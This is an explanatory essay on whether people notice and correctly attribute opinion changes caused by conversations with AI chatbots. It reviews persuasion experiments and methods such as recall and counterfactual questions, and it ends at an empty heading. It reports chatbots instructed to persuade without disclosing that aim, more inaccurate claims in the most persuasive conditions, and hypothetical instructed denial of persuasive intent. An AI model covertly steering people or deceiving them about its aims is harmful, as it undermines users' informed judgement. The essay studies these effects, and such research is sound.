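# Measuring whether people know what changed their minds after talking with AI

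## Why a changed mind and a known cause are different things

Experiments with tens of thousands of participants have shown that conversations with chatbots built on large language models (AI systems that learn to write from huge quantities of text) can change people's opinions. Researchers have paid much less attention to whether participants know that their opinion changed, or what changed it. Attributional accuracy is how well people's reports of whether, how far and why their view changed match what a study shows happened. It matters because people who don't realise that a conversation changed their view have no reason to go back and check whether it should have.

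In a hypothetical case, Ruth is lukewarm about a proposal that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing cost more as a result. She discusses it for ten minutes with a chatbot, which gives her some figures on energy prices and responds to her worry about heating bills. By the end she is clearly more favourable. When a friend asks what happened, Ruth says she thought it through herself.

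Is she right? It depends what she means, because her sentence runs four questions together.

- Did her view move? Ruth might be more favourable than she was at teatime and sincerely believe that she felt this way all along.
- Which ideas came from the AI? The point about heating bills may have appeared first on the screen, and she may now remember it as her own.
- Was the AI steering her? Somebody may have instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy, or it may have had no such instruction and simply answered what she typed.
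- What moved her? She may credit the energy figures when the friendly tone did most of the work, or the other way round.

A person can get any of these right and the rest wrong. Ruth could know that she changed her mind, and which facts she got from the chatbot, without suspecting that anyone had set it up to persuade her. She could notice the attempt to persuade her but wrongly conclude that it had no effect. She could also misremember the heating-bills point as her own but correctly identify it as what convinced her.

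Ruth may also be right when she says "I thought it through myself." She may have weighed each argument, rejected the weak ones and changed her mind because of the good ones. People can think something through using material that someone else supplied, and most people get most of their political facts that way. So her statement is not evidence of hidden influence until someone establishes what happened in each of the four respects.

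### Two ideas from psychology

Choice blindness is failing to notice that an answer presented as one's own is not the answer one gave. Researchers test for it by secretly changing a person's answer before showing it back to them. If Ruth had marked herself mildly against the policy and an experimenter handed back a form marked mildly in favour, she might accept it as hers. Someone who can't recognise their earlier answer may struggle to tell whether their view has changed, because they have little to compare their present view with. Their account of what changed it may also be unreliable, since people who miss the switch may go on to explain an answer they never gave. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving reasons that do not describe what produced a choice or belief.

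Source monitoring is the mental process of judging where a memory, idea or belief came from. Memories don't reliably include their source, so people infer it from the clues they have and sometimes get it wrong. Mistaking the chatbot's point about heating bills for one's own would be an error of this kind, called a source misattribution. Source monitoring addresses the question of which ideas came from the AI.

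Neither choice blindness nor source monitoring is enough by itself to show that people don't notice when AI persuades them. In a choice-blindness test the experimenter alters a record, and nobody needs to have argued with the participant. Missing an altered form is quite different from failing to notice that ten minutes of argument changed one's mind. In source monitoring, Ruth could forget who brought up heating bills and still remember that the conversation won her over. She could also misattribute an idea that had no influence on her. Both ideas do establish that a person's own account can fail in particular ways, which is a reason to test for those failures in conversations with AI. Steering detection, meaning whether people notice that an AI system was pushing them towards a particular answer or product, needs a separate test because neither idea has much bearing on it.

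### How researchers measure AI persuasion

Any such test has to compare people's reports with a measurement of what the conversation did. Suppose Ruth had her conversation as part of a study and rated the policy before and after. The difference between her two ratings would mix the chatbot's influence with everything else that affected her answers. People give slightly different answers when they answer the same question twice. Spending ten minutes thinking about a policy, or writing down one's reasons, may also shift a view without any persuader.

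The standard solution is random assignment, in which chance decides who talks to the persuasive AI and who has a control conversation with an AI about something unrelated. The groups should then be alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and anything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Whatever would have shifted people's answers anyway shifts both groups. The difference between the groups' average final answers is therefore the experimental effect, the change that the persuasive conversation caused.

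The largest study of this type is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). The researchers recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and collected 76,977 completed participations from 42,357 people. The persuasive conversations used 19 language models and covered 707 political positions. The researchers instructed the models to persuade the person without revealing that goal. Conversations lasted two to ten turns, averaging seven turns and nine minutes. The control conversations were about topics like cats or working in an office.

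Everybody rated their assigned policy before and after on three scales from 0 to 100: how much they supported it, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" score so that a higher score always meant a more favourable view, then averaged the three. If Ruth began with 45 for support, 60 for "bad idea" (which reverses to 40) and 50 for good consequences, her starting score would be 45. If she finished with 58, 45 (which reverses to 55) and 58, her final score would be 57, a rise of 12 points.

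Those 12 points don't measure the chatbot's effect on Ruth. If people in the persuasive conversations finish with an average of 60.4 and people in the control conversations with 51, the experimental effect is 9.4 points, but that is an average over the group. Ruth might have gone up three points after a control conversation about cats, or down five. Nobody can find out, because she can't go through the same evening twice. The ratings taken beforehand don't solve this. Hackenburg and colleagues used them to estimate the average more precisely by adjusting for where each person started.

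Because of this limit, a study of self-knowledge usually can't tell whether one person's account of their own change is right, so it has to compare averages instead. The attribution gap, for example, is the experimental effect minus the average effect people report when asked what they would have answered without the conversation.

### How large the effects are

In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasive conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points on the 100-point scale, and 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the position. With the combinations of model, training, instructions and personal tailoring that a statistical model predicted would persuade best, the effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among those who initially disagreed. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved readers 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more.

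A month after people talked with GPT-4o, researchers found that 36% of the immediate effect on their attitudes remained from one set of conversations and 42% from another. These figures don't measure how much of the conversations people still remembered. People seem likely to misattribute the source of a view when they still hold it but have forgotten where it came from, though the persistence of the view alone can't show that they did.

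These results also come from people whom researchers paid to discuss a political topic, and ordinary use may look very different. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found an effect of only 0.034 standard deviations from covert arguments, compared with 0.36 from one openly persuasive conversation.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that language models were about as persuasive as people. The difference was a Hedges' g of 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by how widely individual answers spread, with a correction for small samples. Because the comparison was with human persuaders, the 0.02 doesn't mean that AI barely persuades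 anyone, and it doesn't measure how far either AI or people move opinion compared with no persuasion. The individual results also varied a great deal. About three quarters of that variation reflected real differences between studies and the rest was chance, so "about as persuasive as people" is an average over quite different situations.

The pooled studies are also old for this field. The search for them ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested somewhat newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found them clearly more persuasive than campaign-style video. Chatbots raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants in the US by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. These figures are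 changes in the share of people on one side of a question, so they aren't directly comparable to the 9.4 points above, which is a movement along a scale. The typical chatbot wrote over 600 words and the video lasted a minute at most, so part of the advantage may come from the amount of argument people received.

### Why the effect size leaves awareness open

Two experiments could both find an effect of 9.4 points even if their participants differed in whether they knew their minds had changed. In one, all the participants might say that the conversation made them more favourable, estimate the change at about nine points, and name the argument that caused it. In the other, everyone might insist that they have always held their current view. The effect would still be the same if the final answers were identical, because it is calculated only from those answers. A larger effect wouldn't show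 whether participants were aware of the change either. Large changes might be easier to notice, but researchers would have to test that guess.

Most researchers have not collected the data such a test requires. Hölbling and colleagues observe that studies of AI persuasion almost exclusively report outcomes such as attitude change and don't measure the psychological processes behind them. Hackenburg and colleagues did ask participants to explain in their own words why their attitude had changed, but first showed them their scores from before and after the conversation and the direction of the change. This is a sensible way to collect reasons, but it can't reveal whether people had noticed a change, because the researchers had just told them about it. In two of their three studies, they also asked whether the messages had argued for or against the policy, which comes closer to measuring steering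 detection. But Ruth could correctly answer "for" and still believe the chatbot was giving its honest assessment.

Asking people how much they learned doesn't measure whether they know what changed their minds. In the second study of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the versions of the conversation that participants said taught them more also changed attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.85. For behaviour the correlation was −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 0.85 correlation compares versions of the conversation, not individual people. A participant may feel well informed and still not know that their view moved, or may think that what they learned confirmed their existing opinion.

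The remedy is to measure awareness as a separate outcome. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) did this for shopping. It measured how many people chose a sponsored product, and also whether people noticed any promotion and could identify the promoted products.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Hölbling and colleagues use "persuasion" to mean a deliberate attempt to influence someone's beliefs, attitudes or intentions through communication. The term is neutral and covers both a doctor who talks a patient into a vaccination and a campaigner at the door. When a chatbot persuades someone, the intent may be that of whoever wrote its instructions.

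Deception means deliberately getting someone to believe something false, whether about the facts or about who is talking and why. If Ruth asked the chatbot whether it was trying to convince her and it denied this on instruction, that would be deception. People reasonably disagree about whether it is deception when the chatbot merely doesn't volunteer its aim, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. False claims aren't necessarily deception. In the most persuasive conditions of that study, 30% of the AI's claims were rated inaccurate in fact-checking, compared with 16% on average. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models producing many facts may run out of reliable ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts and evidence.

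Manipulation is the most disputed of the three words. Roughly, it is influence that gets around a person's judgement, for instance through pressure, flattery or a weakness they would rather not have exploited. It can work without any falsehood, and the person may be aware of it, as when someone knowingly gives in to a guilt trip. If Ruth forgot within a week that a chatbot had given her a good argument, that wouldn't mean she had been manipulated. She might also correctly identify a statistic as what changed her mind, even if the statistic was wrong.

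## Deciding what counts as a correct report

A researcher has to know the right answer to say that Ruth is wrong about her own change of mind. The right answer comes from a different source for each of the four questions.

| What Ruth reports | What to compare it with | Can researchers mark her individually? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether her view moved | The answer she recorded before the conversation | Yes |
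| Which ideas came from the AI | The conversation log | Yes |
| Whether the AI was steering her | The AI's instructions, checked against the log | Yes, if researchers know the instructions |
| What moved her | Average answers in randomly assigned groups | No |

The first three rows can be checked against the participant's own record. If Ruth marked 45 before the conversation and now says she marked 55, she is off by ten points. The log shows whether she or the chatbot first mentioned heating bills, although it can't show whether she had read the same point in a newspaper the week before.

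People sometimes misreport a recorded fact for ordinary reasons such as inattention. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), some participants saw search results with an AI summary and others saw results without one. When the researchers asked whether they had seen a summary, 387 of 2,004 people answered incorrectly. One participant later wrote to say that they had answered "no" by mistake because they had been concentrating on other things.

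An AI may not do what it was instructed to do. Velez and colleagues told a chatbot to argue against each participant's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Over eight weeks, 40% of those participants never had a conversation that mentioned it. If one of them says the chatbot never pushed a view on basic income, the conversation log supports that answer, even though the chatbot was instructed to push one. The log is the fairer standard for what a person could have noticed, but researchers still need the instructions to tell whether anyone asked the chatbot to make the arguments that appear in the log.

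Sometimes there is no steering instruction to detect. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured how much language models in their default configuration influence people's policy views. The only instruction in the main condition was not to disclose the model's name or company. A participant in that study whose views moved several points and who reported no hidden agenda would be correct.

### Why nobody can mark one person's account of the cause

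No record could show what changed Ruth's mind, because no one can observe the answer she would have given at the same moment without the conversation. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Her earlier rating could substitute for the missing answer under two assumptions that Holland sets out. The first is that her answer without the conversation would have stayed the same over time. The second is that rating the policy once, before the conversation, did not affect her later rating. These assumptions are reasonable for a light switch, so flicking it once is enough to show what it does, but they are much less reasonable for a person who has just spent time thinking about a policy.

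A shopping experiment shows how the second assumption can fail. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated each of four products after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or a set of customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers counted each change in rating as the influence of whatever the person had just read. AI summaries changed ratings much more when people read them before the reviews than after. So the measured influence of a summary on a particular shopper depended partly on what that shopper had already read.

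Wang and colleagues then compared these changes with how participants ranked the sources for helpfulness. Participants ranked the more influential source higher in about two thirds of cases. In about 28% of cases they ranked the reviews higher although the AI summary had moved them more, and they made the opposite error in only about 5%. This imbalance may well mean that people underestimate AI's influence on them. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and they asked about helpfulness rather than influence. A shopper could be put off a camera by the summary, find that the reviews confirmed it in useful detail, and sensibly call the reviews more helpful.

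Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect despite the missing answer, but Holland warns that the average may be irrelevant to any particular person. An average effect of ten points could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that half moved twenty and the rest didn't move. In the second case, half of the people who say "it had no effect on me" could be right. Researchers can check whether the effect differs between subgroups, as it did for people who initially disagreed in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. If the subgroups look alike, a constant effect becomes more plausible, but that doesn't prove that Ruth moved by the average amount.

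### How much of a movement went unnoticed

Whether a rating moved is easier to deal with, because both ends of the movement are on record. Researchers can ask people to recall their first answer and then calculate:

Unnoticed share of movement = (recalled start − actual start) ÷ (final answer − actual start)

Suppose somebody moves from 3 to 6 on a seven-point scale and recalls starting at 5. They moved three points but think they moved one. The share of the movement that went unnoticed is (5 − 3) ÷ (6 − 3), or two thirds. A share of zero means they recalled their starting point correctly, and a share of one means they think they have always held their present view. A negative share means they think they moved further than they did.

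Psychologists already use this ratio to study hindsight bias, people's tendency to believe, after learning an answer, that they knew it all along. *Hindsight Bias From 3 to 95 Years of Age* (Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a woman who guesses that a piano has 50 keys, learns that it has 88, and then recalls having guessed 75. Her recalled guess is 25 keys higher than her original guess, which is about 66% of the 38-key gap between her original guess and the right answer. In a persuasion study, the person's final answer is used instead of the right answer.

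The ratio works badly when people haven't moved much. Suppose two people start at 40 on a 100-point scale and recall starting at 45. The one who finishes at 60 gets a share of 25%, while the one who finishes at 41 gets 500%. Their average is over 260%, a meaningless figure that comes almost entirely from the person who hardly moved. If somebody doesn't move at all, the calculation divides by zero.

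A subtler problem is that noise in the ratings can look like a change of mind that went unnoticed. Suppose a man's opinion stays at 50, but he marks 46 the first time and 54 the second, then recalls his first mark as 50. The formula gives (50 − 46) ÷ (54 − 46) = 1/2, which would mean he missed half of his change of mind, even though his opinion never changed.

Excluding everyone whose answer didn't change is risky. It could remove much of the data, since between 23% and 60% of the ratings in the study by Wang and colleagues showed no change, depending on the condition. The final answer is also partly a result of the conversation, so excluding people based on it may leave persuaded and control groups that are no longer alike.

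For their main measure of memory bias, Bernstein and colleagues replaced the ratio with a difference, which is less vulnerable to extreme values, and took each participant's median. They also had people try to recall some guesses without having learned the right answer, because memories drift anyway. The equivalent in a persuasion study is to ask the control group to recall their starting answers too. If the starting answers people recall are on average five points too favourable in the persuaded group and one point too favourable in the control group, the persuasive conversation added an average of four points of error. The unnoticed share is still useful for explaining a clear case like the move from 3 to 6, but the difference in points is a safer main result.

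### The attribution gap

A person can correctly recall their old answer without knowing what effect the AI had. Ruth could remember her 45 perfectly and still attribute the whole rise to a news story she read that morning. The counterfactual question of what she would have answered without the conversation is meant to address this.

Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, developed this type of question for opinion surveys and showed how to test the answers. Nobody can check Ruth's guess about what she would have said. But if people in the persuaded group guess well, their guesses should on average match the control group's actual answers, because people were assigned to the groups at random.

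The attribution gap follows from two subtractions:

Experimental effect = persuaded group's mean final answer − control group's mean final answer

Reported effect = persuaded group's mean final answer − persuaded group's mean counterfactual guess

Attribution gap = experimental effect − reported effect = mean counterfactual guess − control group's mean final answer

Suppose the persuaded group finishes at 62 and the control group at 52. The persuaded group guesses that it would have answered 58 without the conversation. The experimental effect is 10 (62 − 52), the reported effect is 4 (62 − 58), and the gap between them is 6. The 62 cancels out, so the gap also equals the guess of 58 minus the control group's 52.

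Whether a report counts as correct depends on how close the participant's guess is to the control group's average. If the control conversation drifts onto the policy and moves people towards the same position, that average rises and the gap shrinks, even though nobody's self-knowledge has improved. *DeliberationBench* guarded against this by instructing its control chatbot to talk only about travel, because participants had just answered policy questions and might have steered the conversation towards them.

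Measuring the gap also requires a reasonably large study. If individual answers and guesses both have a standard deviation of 25 points, a gap of 6 points would have a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 9 with 500 people in each group. With 100 in each group, the interval would be about −1 to 13, which is compatible with no gap.

People can err in the other direction too. If the persuaded group had guessed 48, the reported effect would be 14 and the gap −4, meaning that people gave the conversation more credit than it deserved. Graham and Coppock found both errors in a single experiment. They told some participants that a colleague had accused Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, of sexual harassment, and measured support for him on a seven-point scale. Among Republicans the news reduced support by 2.01 points, but their answers implied a loss of only 1.07. Among Democrats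 it had practically no effect, but their answers implied a loss of 0.49. (These implied losses also include guesses from the control group about how the news would have affected them, so they are slightly different from the reported effect defined above.)

A small overall gap can result from larger errors that cancel out. Republicans understated the damage by 0.94 points and Democrats overstated it by 0.51, so the average error in a sample split equally between them would be only about 0.2. Across ten pieces of information and two parties, the effect implied by people's guesses differed significantly from the experimental effect in 6 of 20 comparisons. Graham and Coppock therefore treat the answers as people's beliefs about what affected them, not as measures of the true effect on each person.

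People may also know which of two conversations influenced them more without knowing how much either did. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants moved further towards the AI's position when checking facts than when evaluating opinions (15.4 points against 10.9), and they correctly rated the AI's influence as higher for facts (66.6 against 54.5). But we can't convert an influence rating of 66.6 into points of movement, so nobody can tell whether it was too high. The counterfactual question avoids this problem by asking for an answer on the original scale.

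People sometimes recognize that they have been influenced. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that participants acknowledged being influenced when an AI used their personal information in its arguments, although nobody had explicitly told them it was doing so. Their rankings still changed, so accurately reporting influence does not mean that a person resisted it.

### What makes a question about awareness fair

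A gap between what happened and what people report could come from a bad question. In their 2014 critical review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks argue that many famous demonstrations of unconscious influence have this flaw. They say a fair test of awareness should be relevant, immediate, sensitive and reliable.

A question is relevant if it asks about the information people used. In a 1970s experiment, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the rightmost pair. They said they had chosen on quality and denied that position mattered. Newell and Shanks think the shoppers may have been correct. If they looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the last, they were judging quality, and position only determined which pair they looked at last. The researchers should have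 asked whether people compared the pairs in sequence. Similarly, Ruth might say that energy prices changed her mind and not mention the chatbot. If the chatbot's figures gave her a new belief about energy prices, and that belief changed her view of the policy, her answer is accurate but incomplete. Someone who wants to know where the belief came from has to ask that separately.

Immediacy means asking during the conversation or as soon as possible afterwards, before people forget. But a question about influence in the middle of the conversation may make people wary and change the effect under study. Researchers usually compromise by taking the final rating first and asking about awareness straight after it.

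A sensitive question gives people the same cues they had when they first answered. For Ruth, that means showing her the same policy statement and scale again, since "did anything change?" gives her very few cues. Her earlier rating should stay hidden, because it would tell her the answer.

A question is reliable if the answers don't depend on irrelevant pressures, such as wanting to look independent or to please the researcher. Its wording can also distort the answers.

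A real survey item shows how hard it is to meet all four. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants rated whether their decision "was based on my own judgment rather than on the agent's influence". This wording treats judgement and influence as alternatives, but Ruth may have used her judgement on arguments that the agent supplied, in which case neither agreeing nor disagreeing would be accurate. Agreeing is also the more flattering answer. Participants saw the item after the persuasion tasks were over, among questions about the tutorial and their engagement, with no reminder of the agent's arguments. The study had no way to check whether a particular person's answer was true. A counterfactual question straight after the final rating would at least produce a number that researchers could compare with the control group.

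The four criteria are less controversial than the conclusion Newell and Shanks drew from them, that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influence on decisions. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) objected that unwary readers might conclude such influences never occur. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that studies of unconscious influence are only as compelling as their measures of awareness, and that researchers often use poor measures. A study of AI persuasion doesn't have to settle that dispute, but if its question fails the criteria, it may count people as unaware when they had no good opportunity to say what they knew.

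## Testing whether people notice that their view has moved

Suppose Ruth rated the net zero policy at 45 before talking to the chatbot and at 57 afterwards. Researchers could use any of these questions to find out whether she noticed:

- The recall question: "Before the conversation you rated this policy from 0 to 100. What number did you give?"
- The change question: "Did the conversation make you more favourable to this policy, less favourable, or neither?"
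- The counterfactual question: "Suppose you hadn't had the conversation. What number from 0 to 100 would you have given this policy just now?"

Researchers can score Ruth's individual answer only on the recall question. For the other two, they have to compare her whole group's answers with the experimental effect. The questions also fail in different ways, and the change question fails badly enough that it's best avoided.

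### Recalling an earlier answer

The classic experiment on recall is reported in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (Goethals and Reckman, 1973). High school students gave their opinion on bussing, the policy of transporting American pupils to schools outside their neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. They then discussed it in small groups of people who agreed with them, except that one member of each group was secretly working for the researchers and argued strongly for the other side. The students tended to move towards that person's position. According to *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018), when the students recalled their starting opinions, their answers were closer to their new opinions than to their original ones.

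Wolfe and Williams ran a similar test with reading instead of discussion. At the start of a semester, psychology students rated from 1 to 9 how far they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The researchers invited only students with fairly firm views (ratings of 1 to 3 or 7 to 9). Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of them read a text of about 1,900 words presenting research on one side of the question, randomly assigned to be either the student's own side or the opposite one. After a short break and some memory tests, the students rated their belief again. An experimenter took that sheet away and gave them another, on which they circled the rating they thought they had given at the start of the semester. The researchers repeated the experiment with 117 students, six to ten weeks after the first rating.

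In the averages below, Wolfe and Williams reversed the scores of students who believed in spanking, so everyone starts near the bottom of the scale. A higher number means students held their original belief less strongly.

| | Actual start | After reading | Recalled start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
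| Experiment 2, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Students who read the opposing text in the first experiment moved 1.79 points on average, but they recalled their starting point as 1.35 points higher than it was. The unnoticed share of their movement was therefore about 75% (1.35 ÷ 1.79). The share in the second experiment was also about 75% (1.30 ÷ 1.74).

Some of this error probably has nothing to do with persuasion. In the first experiment, even students who read a text that agreed with them ended up with slightly weaker beliefs. This is probably because the researchers selected people with extreme ratings. Some of them had probably marked a more extreme number than they usually would, so their later answers would move back towards the middle whatever they read. The recollections of students who read a supportive text also moved towards the middle, by 0.42 points in both experiments.

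We can allow for this by subtracting the agreeing group's results from the opposing group's. In the first experiment, that leaves 1.37 points of extra movement and 0.93 points of extra recall error. In the second, it leaves 1.42 and 0.88. Even after this correction, people missed roughly 60 to 70% of the movement. The correction is rough, because the agreeing text may also have had effects and neither experiment included students who read nothing about spanking.

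Students who were better at recognising the text's sentences or listing its evidence were no more accurate about their old beliefs. If the same is true of conversations with AI, a participant who can repeat all of the chatbot's arguments may still be wrong about what they believed beforehand.

Wolfe and Williams conclude that people have poor awareness of changes in their beliefs. I think their results support a slightly weaker claim, because they didn't ask the students whether their beliefs had changed.

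A student could know that the text had shaken her view and still not remember that two months earlier she had circled a 2. She also may not have had much of a view to remember. The researchers chose spanking as the topic partly because most of the students had no children and so were unlikely to be committed to an opinion.

Studies of AI persuasion usually have the opposite problem. If Ruth typed 45 only ten minutes ago, she may remember the number, and a correct answer would be better evidence of her short-term memory than of whether she noticed her view moving. One solution is to copy Wolfe and Williams's timing by collecting the first rating weeks earlier, among questions on other topics, and asking people to recall it soon after the conversation. Opinions may drift during those weeks, but they should drift equally in the control group.

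### Why the past looks like the present

Ross explained errors of this kind in *Relation of Implicit Theories to the Construction of Personal Histories* (1989). He argued that people infer their old opinions more than they recall them. They start from what they think now, then consider whether they are likely to have changed. Most people assume their opinions are fairly stable, so they conclude that they used to think roughly what they think today. This works well when an opinion really is stable, but it produces large errors after a big change.

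The theory also allows for the opposite error. People who expect to have changed may remember their past selves as more different from the present than they really were, and Graham and Coppock cite research showing that people exaggerate how much their personalities have improved. Similarly, a participant who thinks chatbots are extremely persuasive might report a change of mind that never happened.

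Another explanation, suggested by Wolfe and Williams, is that people may rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, which after reading a text is likely to be what the text said. People may also want to look consistent, in which case having just stated a new belief could push them to bring their old one into line with it.

*Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs* (Hessler, Simon and colleagues, 2014), a student research project supervised by Wolfe and Williams, tested whether people recall their old belief less accurately if they state their new one first. Students read a text that opposed their view on whether television violence causes real violence. Some then stated their current belief before recalling their old one, and others did the reverse. Recalling first didn't improve accuracy. The average error was 1.98 points for students who recalled first and 1.47 for those who stated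 their current belief first, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that researchers can ask for the final rating first without making recall less accurate.

In the same project, students whose memory of their old belief was further off were less interested in reading more articles on television violence, on either side (a correlation of −0.26). Such errors may discourage further reading, perhaps because people who think their mind never changes see little point in it, but the correlation could equally mean that curious students paid more attention to their own views.

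### Asking people how they changed

It would be simpler to ask Ruth whether the conversation made her more or less favourable. Pollsters often ask questions like this. In one poll about a 2017 Senate election in Alabama, 29% of voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported him anyway. This is called response substitution, which means answering a different question from the one asked. In this case, people are asked how their view changed and answer by saying where they stand.

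If that explanation is right, people should report less change when they first have a chance to state their position. Graham and Coppock randomly chose some participants to state their position first, and the share reporting any change was 10 percentage points lower among them.

The effect was especially large for a question about the tax cuts that Donald Trump signed in 2017. Participants read a list of the law's provisions. Among Republicans who went straight to the change question, 70% said the information made them more supportive and nobody said less. Among Republicans who first rated their support for the law, 30% said more and 11% said less. These groups were small (37 and 47 people). The list's experimental effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero in both parties, so most of the 70% were probably just saying that they liked the tax cuts.

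Asking people whether their views changed can even misidentify which group changed. When Graham and Coppock asked about the harassment accusation against Tony Cornish, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. Yet in the experiment, only Republicans' support fell.

In 12 of the 20 comparisons, answers to the change question implied an effect in the opposite direction to the experimental effect. Answers to the counterfactual question did so in 3. *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the article, confirms both totals but corrects the article's claim that in all three of the counterfactual question's errors, neither the reported effect nor the experimental effect was distinguishable from zero. That is true of only two. In the third, Democrats' view of Cornish, the loss of support that their answers implied was clearly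 different from zero (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.71 points).

The change question is probably better than its 12 wrong answers out of 20 suggest, even though that is worse than chance. Some of the experimental effects were close to zero, and the direction of such a small estimate is partly luck. The contrast between 12 and 3 is more informative because both questions were compared with the same experiments.

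In a study of AI persuasion, response substitution could produce errors in both directions. Someone who has always supported net zero might say that the chatbot made them more favourable when it had no effect, and researchers would count them as having noticed a change. An opponent whose support rose from 10 to 25 might say "less favourable" because they still oppose the policy, and researchers would count them as unaware.

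### How well the counterfactual question holds up

The counterfactual question reduces this problem by letting people state their position before they guess what it would otherwise have been. *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?* (Barari, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) compared the two questions by randomly assigning one to each of 5,011 Americans surveyed in June 2023, shortly after prosecutors charged Trump with mishandling classified documents.

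Among people planning to vote in the Republican primary, 43% said the indictment made them more likely to vote for Trump and 16% said less likely. When asked the counterfactual question, they put their chance of voting for him at 64.1% on average and guessed it would have been 65.7% if they hadn't known about the indictment. So the change question suggested that the indictment had helped Trump, while the counterfactual question suggested that it had hurt him slightly.

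Barari and colleagues also checked whether the counterfactual question was too coarse to pick up small changes, a reasonable worry about earlier versions with five or seven answers. They used a scale from 0 to 100 and counted even a one-point difference as a change. Partisans still reported far fewer changes in the direction that suited their party than with the change question. But the survey can't show which question was closer to the truth, because over 90% of Americans had already heard about the indictment, so there was no uninformed control group to compare them with.

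Trump's conviction in New York in May 2024 provided a harder test. Researchers were interviewing the same Americans every four weeks, and the verdict came partway through a round. Weeks earlier, about 10% of Trump's supporters had said they wouldn't vote for him if the jury found him guilty. Yet his support was no lower among people interviewed after the verdict than among those interviewed just before it, and the same was true of the people who had said they would leave him. They had been less reliable supporters all along, so they may have used the question to express their doubts about him, which would again be response substitution, the problem the question was meant to prevent.

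This result is less damaging for studies of AI than it looks. Trump's supporters were predicting their reaction to a future event, whereas Ruth would be looking back on a conversation she had just had. The supporters were also comparing a conviction with an acquittal, while the survey compared opinion after the verdict with opinion before it, when many people already expected one outcome or the other. A participant in an experiment is unlikely to have changed their view of net zero beforehand because they expected a chatbot to argue for it.

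Another weakness is that people can answer the counterfactual question by repeating their actual view. When Graham and Coppock asked 4,034 Americans about impeaching Trump over his dealings with Ukraine, 72% gave the same answer for their actual view and for the view they would have held without knowing about the affair. Many of them were probably right that it made no difference. Others may have repeated their answer because that was easier than imagining they didn't know about the affair. Researchers can't tell the two groups apart from these answers.

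### Noticing the influence of a biased algorithm

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) includes an experiment in which 120 people watched moving dots for a second at a time and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They did this 30 times alone, then 30 times with each of three algorithms. One was always accurate, one was erratic, and one was biased, overestimating movement to the right by an average of 25 points. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's answer, so they couldn't copy it.

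Participants still picked up the algorithm's bias. Their estimates were 0.62 points too high on average when they worked alone and 2.66 points too high when they worked with the biased algorithm. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5.

Participants then answered the question "To what extent were your responses influenced by the responses of algorithm A?" on a scale from 1 to 7, and answered the same question about the other two algorithms. They reported about one point more influence from the accurate algorithm than from the biased one. Glickman and Sharot found no difference in how much these two algorithms had actually influenced them, and concluded that people were unaware of the biased algorithm's strong effect.

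That conclusion depends on comparing the increase in bias caused by the biased algorithm with the reduction in error caused by the accurate one, which the researchers had to convert to a common scale. Finding no significant difference on that scale doesn't prove that the influences were equal. Participants, who chose in every round how much weight to give the algorithm in a joint answer, may also have taken "influenced" to mean how much they had chosen to rely on it. In that case, naming the accurate algorithm would be sensible. The experiment makes a good case that people give a biased source less credit for influencing them than an accurate one, but it can't show how much influence they missed.

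It's also uncertain how far the result applies to opinions. Someone judging dots has no earlier view to defend and hears no arguments. They make a fresh estimate each time, and their sense of what counts as "mostly moving right" gradually shifts. Ruth already has a view about net zero and can remember the chatbot giving her reasons to change it, which should make the influence easier to notice. The dot task is a better model for AI that nudges people repeatedly without arguing, such as a writing assistant that suggests slanted phrases.

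### Showing people their earlier answers

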